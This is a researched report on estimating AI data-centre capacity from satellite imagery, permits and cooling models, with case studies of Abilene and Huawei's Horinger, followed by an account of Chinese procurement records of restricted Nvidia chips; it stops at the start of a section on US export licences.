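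Permits can give details that the images don't show. A data centre in the US normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, which lists the number of generators and their power. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site, so the generators' combined capacity gives a second estimate of the site's power. But Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that. Gas turbines also need air permits, and the applications can include blueprints, the address and the number of planned buildings. However, some local governments don't put permits online, and NDAs with officials can keep other details from the public.

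Permits and announcements describe plans, so the researchers compare them with images of the sites. Microsoft stopped work on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025, which will probably delay that phase. In the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found an image from 18 days earlier showing unfinished foundations. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its original opening date, the third quarter of 2025, was also wrong. Its April announcement gave December 2026 for the first phase.

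Aerial and satellite images can also show when a company breaks the rules. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although according to the Federation the company had permits for only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

### From cooling capacity to H100-equivalents

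Each type of cooling unit needs its own calculation. An air-cooled chiller blows air over coils of refrigerant and has many small fans, while a cooling tower evaporates water and has a few very large ones. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of products and fitted a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, floor area, and number and size of fans. The rest of the method is a chain of multiplications and divisions:

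1. IT power = heat capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
2. Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE
3. Number of AI chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
4. Computing speed = number of chips × 8-bit speed of one chip
5. H100e = computing speed ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The cooling overhead in step 1 allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's maximum total power divided by its maximum IT power. Its default value is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The overheads in step 3 cover the rest of the server and other IT equipment. Their combined factor is 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 servers, and the researchers use the same factor for other companies' chips. The number in step 5 is the 8-bit speed of one H100.

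Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of step 1. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit puts their capacity at 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute equal one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies:

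144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by only about 0.6%, but both describe what the towers can do under standard conditions, and neither measures how much heat the computers inside produce. The researchers also adjusted their model to fit reference data that probably included this site. The building's IT power must be lower than its cooling capacity, and with a peak PUE of 1.2 it would be between 175 and 210 MW.

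Step 3 requires knowing the type of chip, which satellite images can't show. If the owner has not disclosed it, the researchers infer it from what the company was buying at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, for example, they would assume a mix of two recent generations of Google's own TPUs. When they know how many chips a site has, they can instead calculate its power from the chips. They consider this more reliable than counting fans, but they rarely have that number.

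### Abilene: six estimates for one building

The Abilene campus belongs to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, and Oracle owns the chips. Crusoe, the developer, published figures for the site's power capacity and number of chips in a 2024 report. Images of the site show substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines, each of which gives some indication of how much power the site can use.

Epoch AI has six estimates of the total facility power of one building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some are reported figures and others come from the cooling and chip models. The researchers judged 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, to be the most trustworthy and consistent estimate, and used it instead of an average. Across the eight buildings Crusoe planned, the range would be 1,112 to 1,520 MW, with 1,176 MW as the chosen value. The 408 MW gap between the lowest and highest estimates is larger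 than the 300 MW total of the original Colossus.

The remaining steps are easy to follow if we suppose that all the chips are Nvidia GB200s, which have a rated power of 1,200 watts each and an 8-bit speed of 5 × 10^15 operations per second:

- **IT power.** At a peak PUE of 1.4, a building with 147 MW in total has 147 ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW for its computers.
- **Chips.** Each chip needs 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 watts with its share of the other equipment, so 105 MW can supply about 50,300.
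- **H100e.** Each chip is worth 5 ÷ 1.979 = 2.53 H100s, which makes about 127,000 H100e per building.

Eight such buildings would have 840 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100e. In late November, Epoch AI estimated 824 MW and 1.019 million H100e for the campus. The match shows that the published method gives roughly the published answer, but it doesn't confirm that answer, because an error in the power figure would carry through every later step.

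Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, which is based on a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives Abilene about 820 MW of IT power. This is reassuring, but SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images and may have relied on the same company statements, so both groups could have made the same mistake.

### Horinger: fewer documents and more assumptions

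Huawei publicly announced its Horinger campus, and land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony. It did not need to hide the project, but it has published much less about the site's contents than Crusoe did about Abilene. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on November 6, 2026, the researchers estimate that the site has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e. They reached these totals building by building:

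| Building | In operation | Main evidence | IT power added | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | Moving fans, later water vapour | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | Moving fans, parked cars | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | Moving fans | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 (forecast) | Local government filing | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6 | February 2028 (forecast) | Construction under way | 135 MW | 37,000 |

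Spinning fans show up in satellite images because many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade leaves coloured fringes. In March 2026 vapour rose from the towers at Building 1 but not from those at Building 4, where a crane was still working, so the researchers did not yet count Building 4 as fully operational. These signs show whether the cooling is running but not how hard, so a half-empty building can look the same as a full one.

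The forecasts need further assumptions. According to a local government announcement, Building 2 completed an official acceptance step around September 23, and the researchers allowed three more months for installing servers. For Building 6, they averaged the construction times of earlier buildings on the site with that of a similar Huawei building in Wuhu.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news article about the research, gives some intermediate figures. The four buildings that are complete or nearly so have a capacity of 286 MW. Multiplying this by 0.76 gives 217 MW, almost exactly the 216 MW that the database forecasts once Building 2 opens. The factor appears to be the rack occupancy rate, the share of server slots in use, which was about 76% for the Horinger New Area as a whole. The Epoch AI entry confirms that the researchers applied this rate to every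 building.

This assumption affects the estimate a good deal, and images of the roof cannot confirm it. The New Area is a development zone with many other owners, and a new Huawei site might be fuller or emptier than its neighbours. If every rack in the three working buildings were in use, the estimate would rise from 170 MW to about 224 MW, and from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e. At half occupancy, it would fall to 112 MW and about 53,000 H100e.

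The researchers estimate that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, and 8,000 older 910Bs, based partly on estimates of Huawei's chip sales. According to Xataka, Huawei's own figures make one 910C equivalent to 0.76 of an H100. The 910Cs therefore provide 105,000 × 0.76 = 79,800 H100 equivalents, nearly all of the site's estimated total. Someone who thought Huawei had filled the site with older chips would estimate much less computing power from the same pictures.

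The substation and backup generators give a rough check on the power estimate. Xataka reports 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the generators, compared with 286 MW from the cooling model. The three figures may not measure quite the same thing, since a substation also has to power the cooling. They are close enough to rule out a gross error, such as a site five times larger, but they cannot confirm the occupancy rate or the type of chip.

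Official statistics are of limited help. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that the Horinger area has 62 data centre projects at various stages and about 150,000 petaflop/s of installed computing capacity, of which 146,000 are for AI. The officials did not break the total down by site or state its numerical precision. At 8 bits, the estimate for Huawei's campus alone is 160,000 petaflop/s, more than the official total for the whole area. At 16 bits, AI chips typically run at half that speed, so Huawei would have about 80,000 petaflop/s, or 55% of the area's AI capacity. The 16-bit figure is more plausible because the area also has data centres owned by China Mobile and several banks. But the estimate for Huawei could also be too high.

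The comparison with American sites is more robust because the difference is large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate dates from early November. By the end of the month Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e, which would reduce Horinger's share to 5.5%. Even if Horinger had twice the estimated capacity, it would have only about a tenth of Colossus 2's.

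The gap in electrical power is smaller. Horinger's 170 MW is almost 14% of the 1,246 MW at Colossus 2. Horinger has about 480 H100e of computing capacity per megawatt and Colossus 2 has about 1,180, a ratio of 2.5. Xataka cites the same ratio from SemiAnalysis for the efficiency of Nvidia's newest chips, and concludes that China lacks chips rather than electricity. That seems right for this site, but the estimates are not independent proof, because the researchers based them on the chips' published specifications.

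The forecast for Building 6 is less convincing. The building would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt, so Huawei's next generation of chips would do less 8-bit work per watt than the current one. The new chips may use power for capabilities that H100e doesn't measure, or one of the two figures may be wrong.

The estimated cost of the existing Horinger site, $6.4 billion, is probably too high. The estimate uses the same figure for every location, $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $12 billion is for land, buildings and electrical equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis visited another Inner Mongolian campus, Envision's Galaxy, and estimated that it cost a fifth as much as comparable American projects. If Huawei saved the same proportion on construction and nothing on chips, Horinger would have cost about $4.8 billion.

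### How large the errors are

The worst published mistake concerned Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. Epoch AI mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat for their size, so its model estimated the building's power at 1.5 GW. The mistake was easy to notice because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, as Epoch AI noted when it disclosed the error. A misidentification that made a 100 MW building look like 150 MW would have been harder to catch, especially in a country with no permits online.

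Cooling designs also differ by company and keep changing. Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips, but it has no obvious fans outside, and the cooling model does not cover it. This is a significant gap because Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the second largest in the database by power. The researchers rely more on permits and company statements for such buildings. They expect Amazon's design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

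Even when analysts identify the cooling units correctly, a unit's actual capacity can be half or twice the modelled one, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice the errors have been smaller: apart from two near-perfect matches, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference values, such as power estimates based on a known number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that any given figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which for Horinger would mean a range of 121 to 238 MW. The uncertainty is probably greater there, because most of the sites in the database are American and better documented. The range also doesn't account for a wrong guess about the chips, which would affect the H100e figure but not the power.

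At Colossus, other evidence narrowed a wide range of power estimates. The cooling equipment suggested anything from 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Because the Memphis utility had published the position and capacity of two substations, one of 8 MW and one of about 150 MW, the capacity of a third could be estimated from an image, which showed that it was about as large as the bigger one. That would bring the site to roughly 300 MW, a total the utility later confirmed.

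### Small sites, hidden sites and unknown users

Satellites are much better at measuring a known site than at finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to finding unknown sites, because even very large data centres can look like ordinary industrial buildings. In rainy regions, cloud can hide a site for long periods. Heat-sensing satellites may help, but nobody has yet shown how well they work for data centres. The company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish features 3.5 metres across.

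For smaller sites, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100e. They studied whether governments could enforce an international agreement on AI, and describe how the visible evidence disappears as a site shrinks:

- **10,000 H100e.** The site needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which are unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres.
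- **1,000 H100e.** It can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- **100 H100e.** It fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The 10 MW figure comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in images. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below. But there were only four below, of between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, so the program was not tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

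A fixed limit in megawatts also allows different amounts of computing capacity depending on the chips. At Abilene's efficiency, 10 MW supports about 12,400 H100e, whereas at Horinger's it supports about 4,800. As chips improve, more computing capacity will fit into a building too small to notice.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government or company might be able to conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the upper end would be difficult. Horinger, at 81,000, is within that range. Huawei did not try to hide it, so the successful estimate there is little evidence of how well outsiders could size a site whose owner had put the cooling equipment underground or disguised it as part of a factory.

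Electricity records can also help locate data centres, if a utility cooperates. A data centre uses power at a nearly constant rate, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, so a large, steady load is not enough to identify an AI data centre. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, some of up to 500 MW.

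Outsiders often cannot find out who uses a data centre, even if they know its size. AI developers rent capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. For a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, operated by the Chinese company VNET, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 221 MW and 123,000 H100e, more than at Horinger, but lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as "possibly" owning and using the chips. The nearby Galaxy campus is for two internet companies that SemiAnalysis did not name. Globaia's *The Build-out* explains that Epoch AI's database labels owners and users as confident, likely or speculative, so anyone who copies a name without its label may present a guess as fact.

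### How much of the world's computing capacity the databases cover

People often quote two very different figures for how much AI computing capacity is publicly documented. Pilz and colleagues estimated 10–20% for their 2025 dataset, while Epoch AI gives 46% for its data centre database on December 3, 2026. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that owners became much more open in the meantime.

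The 2025 dataset is a list of individual AI supercomputers since 2019, compiled mainly from company announcements, the TOP500 and papers about AI models. It leaves out machines whose owners never publicised them. To estimate how much was missing, Pilz and colleagues compared it with several outside totals:

| Part of the dataset | Compared with | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | Estimated production | 20–37% |
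| AMD MI300 | Estimated production | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | Estimated production | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | Estimated production | Under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800, made for China | Estimated sales | Under 1.5% |
| Meta | Reported H100s | 43% |
| Microsoft | Estimated H100s | 14–25% |
| Google | Reported H100s | 5% |
| ByteDance | Reported Nvidia chips | 3% |
| Apple and Tencent | Reported Nvidia chips | 0% |
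| China as a whole | Market estimate of 16-bit speed | 10–20% |

The outside totals are uncertain, and some contradict each other. The dataset covers 10–20% of China's computing speed but hardly any of the Nvidia chips made for that market, because many Chinese announcements give a machine's speed and not its chips. Some give one total for a zone with several data centres, as Horinger's officials did, or count server racks, which outsiders can't easily convert into chips. The researchers found no comparable national total for the United States or any other country, so they could not tell by this measure whether the dataset covers China better or worse than other countries.

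The newer database covers whole data centres, mostly ones that opened in 2024 or later, and the researchers estimate their capacity even if the owner has published nothing. To calculate coverage, they divide the sum by the total capacity of AI chips sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites, with about 15% of the world total. Coverage was 26% at the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI, and 44% in September, when the database had 86 sites. Most of the increase therefore came from adding sites and from the rapid growth of those already listed.

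The 46% also has a wide 90% interval, from 30% to 79%. The numerator and denominator are both estimates that depend partly on assumptions about which company has which chips. Some of the chip data, such as the figures for xAI, comes from the researchers' own analysis of data centres. To try to avoid circular reasoning, they use only the independent part of the data when they infer what a site contains. Much of the remaining capacity may be in data centres of less than 100 MW that nobody has yet examined, or in older ones outside the database's scope, so it isn't necessarily secret.

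Coverage is also uneven between countries. Only three of the 86 sites listed in September were Chinese, and Globaia attributes this to what researchers can verify from open sources, not to where companies are building. The researchers have since been adding foreign sites, using a lower minimum size than for American ones. Customs records are a better guide to national totals, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses them to estimate China's share of AI compute since 2022 at about 10%.

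Staff at the US Federal Reserve also treat the figures for China with caution. They added up the older supercomputer dataset by country, and the notes to *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* describe the Chinese numbers as lower-bound estimates. Their total for China at the end of 2024 is 3.5 × 10^20 operations per second. Pilz and colleagues counted 1.5 × 10^20 for the same year after excluding doubtful entries and possible duplicates, while the market research firm IDC estimated 7.3 × 10^20. The Federal Reserve staff may have used a later version of the data or different rules for what to include. They left China out of their chart of planned capacity because they had too little information about its future projects.

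## Chinese tender records and restricted Nvidia chips

Satellite images can show how large a Chinese data centre is, but not which chips it contains. Chinese public bodies sometimes publish this information themselves. When a university, ministry or military unit wants to buy computers, it often posts a tender online, then a notice naming the winning supplier. Hundreds of these records name Nvidia chips that the US government has tried to keep out of China, and some of the buyers are military units or universities on the Entity List.

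*China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes how the US restricted chip exports to China in stages. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US licence to send Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia then made slower versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which the US restricted a year later. In January 2026, the US began to allow some exports of the H200, an improved H100, but not to organisations on the Entity List. The South China Morning Post's *China acquired US-restricted Nvidia AI chips* notes that buying and selling the chips is legal in mainland China. Chinese buyers have therefore had little reason to hide such purchases from their own government.

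### Why public bodies publish their purchases

China's Government Procurement Law, in force since 2003, requires public bodies such as ministries and universities to publish information about what they buy, except for commercial secrets. Open tenders attract more bidders and make it harder for officials to favour friends' companies. The law does not cover purchases that involve state secrets, and military purchasing follows separate rules.

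The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, advertises to find commercial suppliers that have not worked with it before, because state-owned arms makers have struggled to develop AI. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The PLA was surprisingly open about some sensitive work, such as interfering with satellite signals or making deepfakes. But the collection contains no classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

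According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), even a small public contract can be worth winning because it can lead to contracts the military does not advertise. Outsiders may therefore see a company's first sale to the PLA but not its later ones.

Some published notices omit the buyer's name, which generally indicates a sensitive organisation under state control, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*. One supplier, Shandong Yiran, won a contract with an unnamed military unit in 2021 and another with an unnamed university in Qingdao in 2022. An unnamed university is often a military school. The city and the goods may help an analyst guess which one, but the analyst cannot confirm the guess from the notice.

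### What a notice contains

McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 notices in which the PLA or, less often, a state-owned arms company announced either the winner of an AI-related contract or a purchase from a single supplier. Each notice identifies the winner and the product or service. About three-quarters give the price, and most also list up to three bidders.

These details can still leave the most important facts unclear. *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026), by the US government-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, describes a purchase announced on June 17, 2026 by the national supercomputing centre in Jinan, which has been on the Entity List since 2021. A company in Tianjin won the contract for 148,500 yuan, or about $22,000. The notice lists "RTX5090", a graphics card, and "DGXSPark", evidently Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop AI computer, but gives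 the quantity only as "one batch". At an assumed $3,000 to $5,000 per item, the batch would have contained four to seven items.

The notice gives the brand as Yixin, which belongs to the supplier, so a search for "Nvidia" in that column would miss it. The standard RTX 5090 needs a US licence for export to China, but the centre may have meant the RTX 5090 D, Nvidia's Chinese version, and shortened the name. Ordinary Chinese customers can buy the DGX Spark through Nvidia's sales channels, although Entity List restrictions still apply to the Jinan centre. The notice is therefore good evidence that a blacklisted centre ordered Nvidia equipment, but weaker evidence that it ordered equipment the US keeps out of China altogether.

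### How many purchases researchers have found

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) were among the first to study these records in bulk. *Harnessed Lightning*, their 2021 report, draws on 343 AI contracts that the PLA and state-owned arms companies awarded between April and November 2020. Another CSET study found that the PLA was ordering AI chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan and South Korea.

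The 2025 study by McFaul and colleagues is much larger, covering contracts that 1,560 organisations won in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The researchers define AI broadly enough to include drones and virtual reality equipment, so their figures describe the PLA's suppliers better than its stock of chips.

The company WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the most extensive study of the chips themselves. More than 540 of the records name a chip model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. WireScreen identified 374 companies behind the transactions, from large listed firms to shell companies with one employee. The New York Times' *Chinese Military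 Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) describes the result as more than 500 instances in which military units sought Nvidia chips by name or by specification. The largest buyer among the service branches was the Cyberspace Force, which is responsible for cyberwarfare and reconnaissance.

These are counts of records, not chips, and some of the records date from before the US restricted the model in question. The full study, Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), is available only on request. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, so it benefits from publicity about what such data can reveal, but organisations with different interests have found similar purchases.

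C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for a New York Times investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips (C4ADS, 2024). C4ADS (2026) later found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS considers this count almost certainly too low because it includes only chips that the documents explicitly mention. However, the examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* include two A800s for which Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded a contract, and it is unclear whether they are among the 56.

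Journalists have mostly examined smaller numbers of records. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in March that four universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips over the previous year. Beihang University's had four A100s and the Harbin Institute of Technology's had eight. Both universities belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with close ties to the arms industry. Two other universities had sought similar servers, but it was unclear whether they got them.

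In June, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* identified at least seven military-linked universities trying to buy or rent H200s. The reporters could not tell whether any had succeeded, and they found no evidence that anyone had broken US export rules. More than 25 such universities and laboratories were using or seeking older Nvidia chips.

All these counts miss Nvidia hardware bought as part of a larger purchase. In late 2022 a Cyberspace Force unit in Nanjing awarded a 2.56 million yuan construction contract that also required four Nvidia workstations, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. WireScreen found that military units often wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase would look domestic.

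Failed purchases can inflate a count of requests. The New York Times reported that after the US restrictions of 2022 and 2023, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which develops military supercomputers, could not complete some purchases and had to list them again in another form. Counting both listings would make a drop in supply look like a rise in demand. This may partly explain why WireScreen concludes that the restrictions slowed the military, while Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) found no significant decrease in the number of AI chips that PLA-linked bodies acquired after 2022. Datenna also sells data on China.

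A supplier's identity is weak evidence of what it supplied. The Wire China found that at least 23 Chinese companies on Nvidia's list of partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, and Shandong Yiran, one of the partners, said that its military contracts had included none. Some Nvidia products also do not need a licence for sale in China, and CSET analysts counted at least 27 in 2023.

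### One purchase from request to use

In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two Nvidia H200 chips for its management school. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* cites a record on the university's website dated October 21. The university is one of the Seven Sons, conducts research related to military aircraft and missiles, and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a little-known company, sold the chips for 874,700 yuan (between $120,000 and $135,000, depending on the exchange rate).

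A tender proves only that a buyer wanted something. In June, Bloomberg established that the university's cybersecurity school was seeking to rent H200s, but could not confirm that it had succeeded. Reuters later found two rental contracts that the school had awarded in January, which may have been for the rentals Bloomberg reported.

**Award.** The October record is stronger evidence because it names a seller and a price. Chinese law requires the purchasing agency to verify that a supplier can fulfil the order before it announces the winner. The price is also believable. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, and AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* adds a purchase by the cybersecurity school in September. Together they allow a comparison of prices per chip:

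| Buyer | Chips | Total price (yuan) | Price per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | 2 H200 | 874,700 | 437,350 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | 2 H200 | 796,000 | 398,000 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100 | 769,800 | 256,600 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800 | 489,000 | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100 | 344,000 | 86,000 |
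| Public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100 | 484,800 | 80,800 |

The two H200 prices are within 10% of each other, and so are the two A100 prices, although those buyers are in different cities. Sellers were apparently quoting from a working market, though a seller with no chips could also have quoted the market price.

The Reuters report does not show that the two chips arrived. Similarly, WireScreen's records show that suppliers agreed to deliver, but not that they did, according to the New York Times. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military. The records do not prove that, although it would be very surprising if suppliers had not delivered on any of the contracts.

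The October record also does not show how the chips reached China. CRN's *Supermicro Servers With Nvidia GPUs Sold To China Military-Linked Universities* notes that the servers in Baptista's report may have been legal exports, since Nvidia began selling the A100 more than two years before the US restricted it. That cannot explain the H200, which the US restricted before Nvidia began shipping it. But a small number of licensed H200 sales to China had gone through by July 2026, so the Xi'an chips could have come from a licensed buyer or from smugglers. Customs records are a better source for tracing their route.

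The best evidence that a laboratory has working chips usually comes from the laboratory itself. NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips*, based on an earlier Reuters review, mentions a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University who advertises that his laboratory owns eight H200s. He might exaggerate to attract students, but such a claim is at least evidence that the laboratory has the chips, which an award notice is not.

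Scientific papers are even better evidence of use, because they often describe the hardware behind their results. The same review cites a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities that describes training a model on four H200s to recognise AI-generated images. Military units rarely publish such papers, but their requests sometimes reveal an intended use. In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit in Beijing sought four servers with A100 chips and required them to support hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. There is no comparable evidence for the two chips in Xi'an. A management school seems unlikely to use them to design missiles, though it could share its computers with other departments.

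Rental contracts are harder to trace because the chips stay in someone else's data centre. One of the cybersecurity school's contracts cost 441,700 yuan for seven months' access to a server with eight H200s. That is about 41,000 chip-hours at 10.8 yuan each, close to the 10 yuan per hour another notice gives for an H800. Buying eight H200s at the management school's price would cost 3.5 million yuan, about eight times the rental price.

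The PLA also rents computing capacity. WireScreen describes a 20 million yuan agreement between the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force and Paratera, a company that sells computing time. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, this would pay for 2 million chip-hours, enough to run about 230 chips continuously for a year. The military never takes possession of the chips, so there is no shipment for customs officers to stop. US licences for H200 exports have banned remote use by blacklisted organisations since January 2026, but the records that Reuters reviewed gave little information about the rented servers' location.

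### Whether the quantities are too small to matter

Nvidia does not dispute that the PLA has sought its chips, but argues that the numbers are trivial. A spokesperson told Bloomberg it would be "silly" to think that China's military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip at issue). Another spokesperson, John Rizzo, told the New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare". Tender records partly support the claim about domestic chips, since the PLA has also awarded contracts for systems that use Huawei's AI chips.

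The universities' purchases are tiny. Even if all 56 chips that C4ADS found were as fast as an H100, together they would have less than 0.1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. But the military may have ordered many more than "a few dozen" chips. The largest contract in WireScreen's study is for a cluster of 474 nodes, which the National University of Defense Technology, the designer of the Tianhe supercomputers, bought from the distributor Digital China for 396 million yuan. WireScreen's announcement does not specify the chips. If each node had eight, as many AI servers do, the cluster would contain about 3,800.

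The number of chips also matters less for some tasks than for others. Developers need very large clusters to train a leading AI model from scratch, but Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said one server with eight GPUs is enough to adapt an openly available Chinese model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations. He added that H200s would do this significantly faster than Chinese chips. Password cracking needs even less coordination between chips, since each one can try different passwords.

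Another weakness in Nvidia's argument is that published tenders give only a minimum for the military's purchases, so they cannot show that the total is small. The case for stricter controls also depends on facts missing from the tenders. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which McFaul and Bresnick published shortly before a congressional committee discussed new restrictions in April 2026, presents military procurement documents as evidence for such controls. The documents show persistent demand for American chips, but they rarely show what the PLA achieved with them or whether Huawei's chips would have been adequate.

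### Disappearing records and withheld sources

In spring 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had restricted overseas access to databases of procurement documents, company registrations, patents and academic journals. The newspaper attributed the restrictions partly to American think tank reports that had used such data, including CSET's.

Individual notices also disappear. On November 12, 2026, the day after Reuters reported on the two H200s in Xi'an, AFP could no longer open the notice on the university's website. The cybersecurity school's notice from September was gone too. The timing suggests that the university removed them because of the publicity, but neither school has explained why they are gone. The requests in the 2026 study by Probasco and colleagues are no longer online either. Radio Free Asia linked to an archived copy of the Jinan notice, which readers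 can still check.

Researchers have responded by publishing less about their sources. CSET released the contract data behind its 2021 study so that others could repeat the analysis, as its *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* explains. In 2026, Probasco and colleagues omitted references to individual requests because the documents were sensitive and no longer accessible, and they invited readers with questions to contact them. C4ADS provides its source documents only on request. Burgiss works for Exovera, a data company, and readers need access to its platform to see the records he cites.

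Pilz and colleagues went further and withheld their method for finding Chinese systems, after what had happened to pages cited in earlier reports. A published link can show the authorities which page to remove, and it can expose readers' computers to any malware later added to the page.

These are good reasons for caution, but readers need the original notices to resolve ambiguities like those in the Jinan purchase and the C4ADS list. Without them, readers can catch errors only in what researchers publish. For example, McFaul and colleagues report that the number of award notices rose by 16% between May–December 2023 and the same months of 2024, but their own totals, 1,039 and 1,249, give an increase of 20%. Readers cannot check whether each notice concerned AI. The researchers decided this using keywords and a language model, with a human reviewer where the two disagreed. One compromise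 would be to deposit archived copies of the notices with a library that admits vetted researchers, so that others could check the work without anyone publishing the links.

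## Nvidia chip exports: confidential licences and public customs records

Chinese tender records can show who ordered a restricted Nvidia chip, but rarely how it crossed the border. Governments have better records of this. The US Commerce Department knows which sales it has licensed, though the law forbids it to publish most details. Customs services publish import and export figures, but in categories too broad to single out AI chips. Researchers have therefore combined customs data with court cases and press reports to estimate how many chips smugglers have taken into China.

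### What the Commerce Department may not publish

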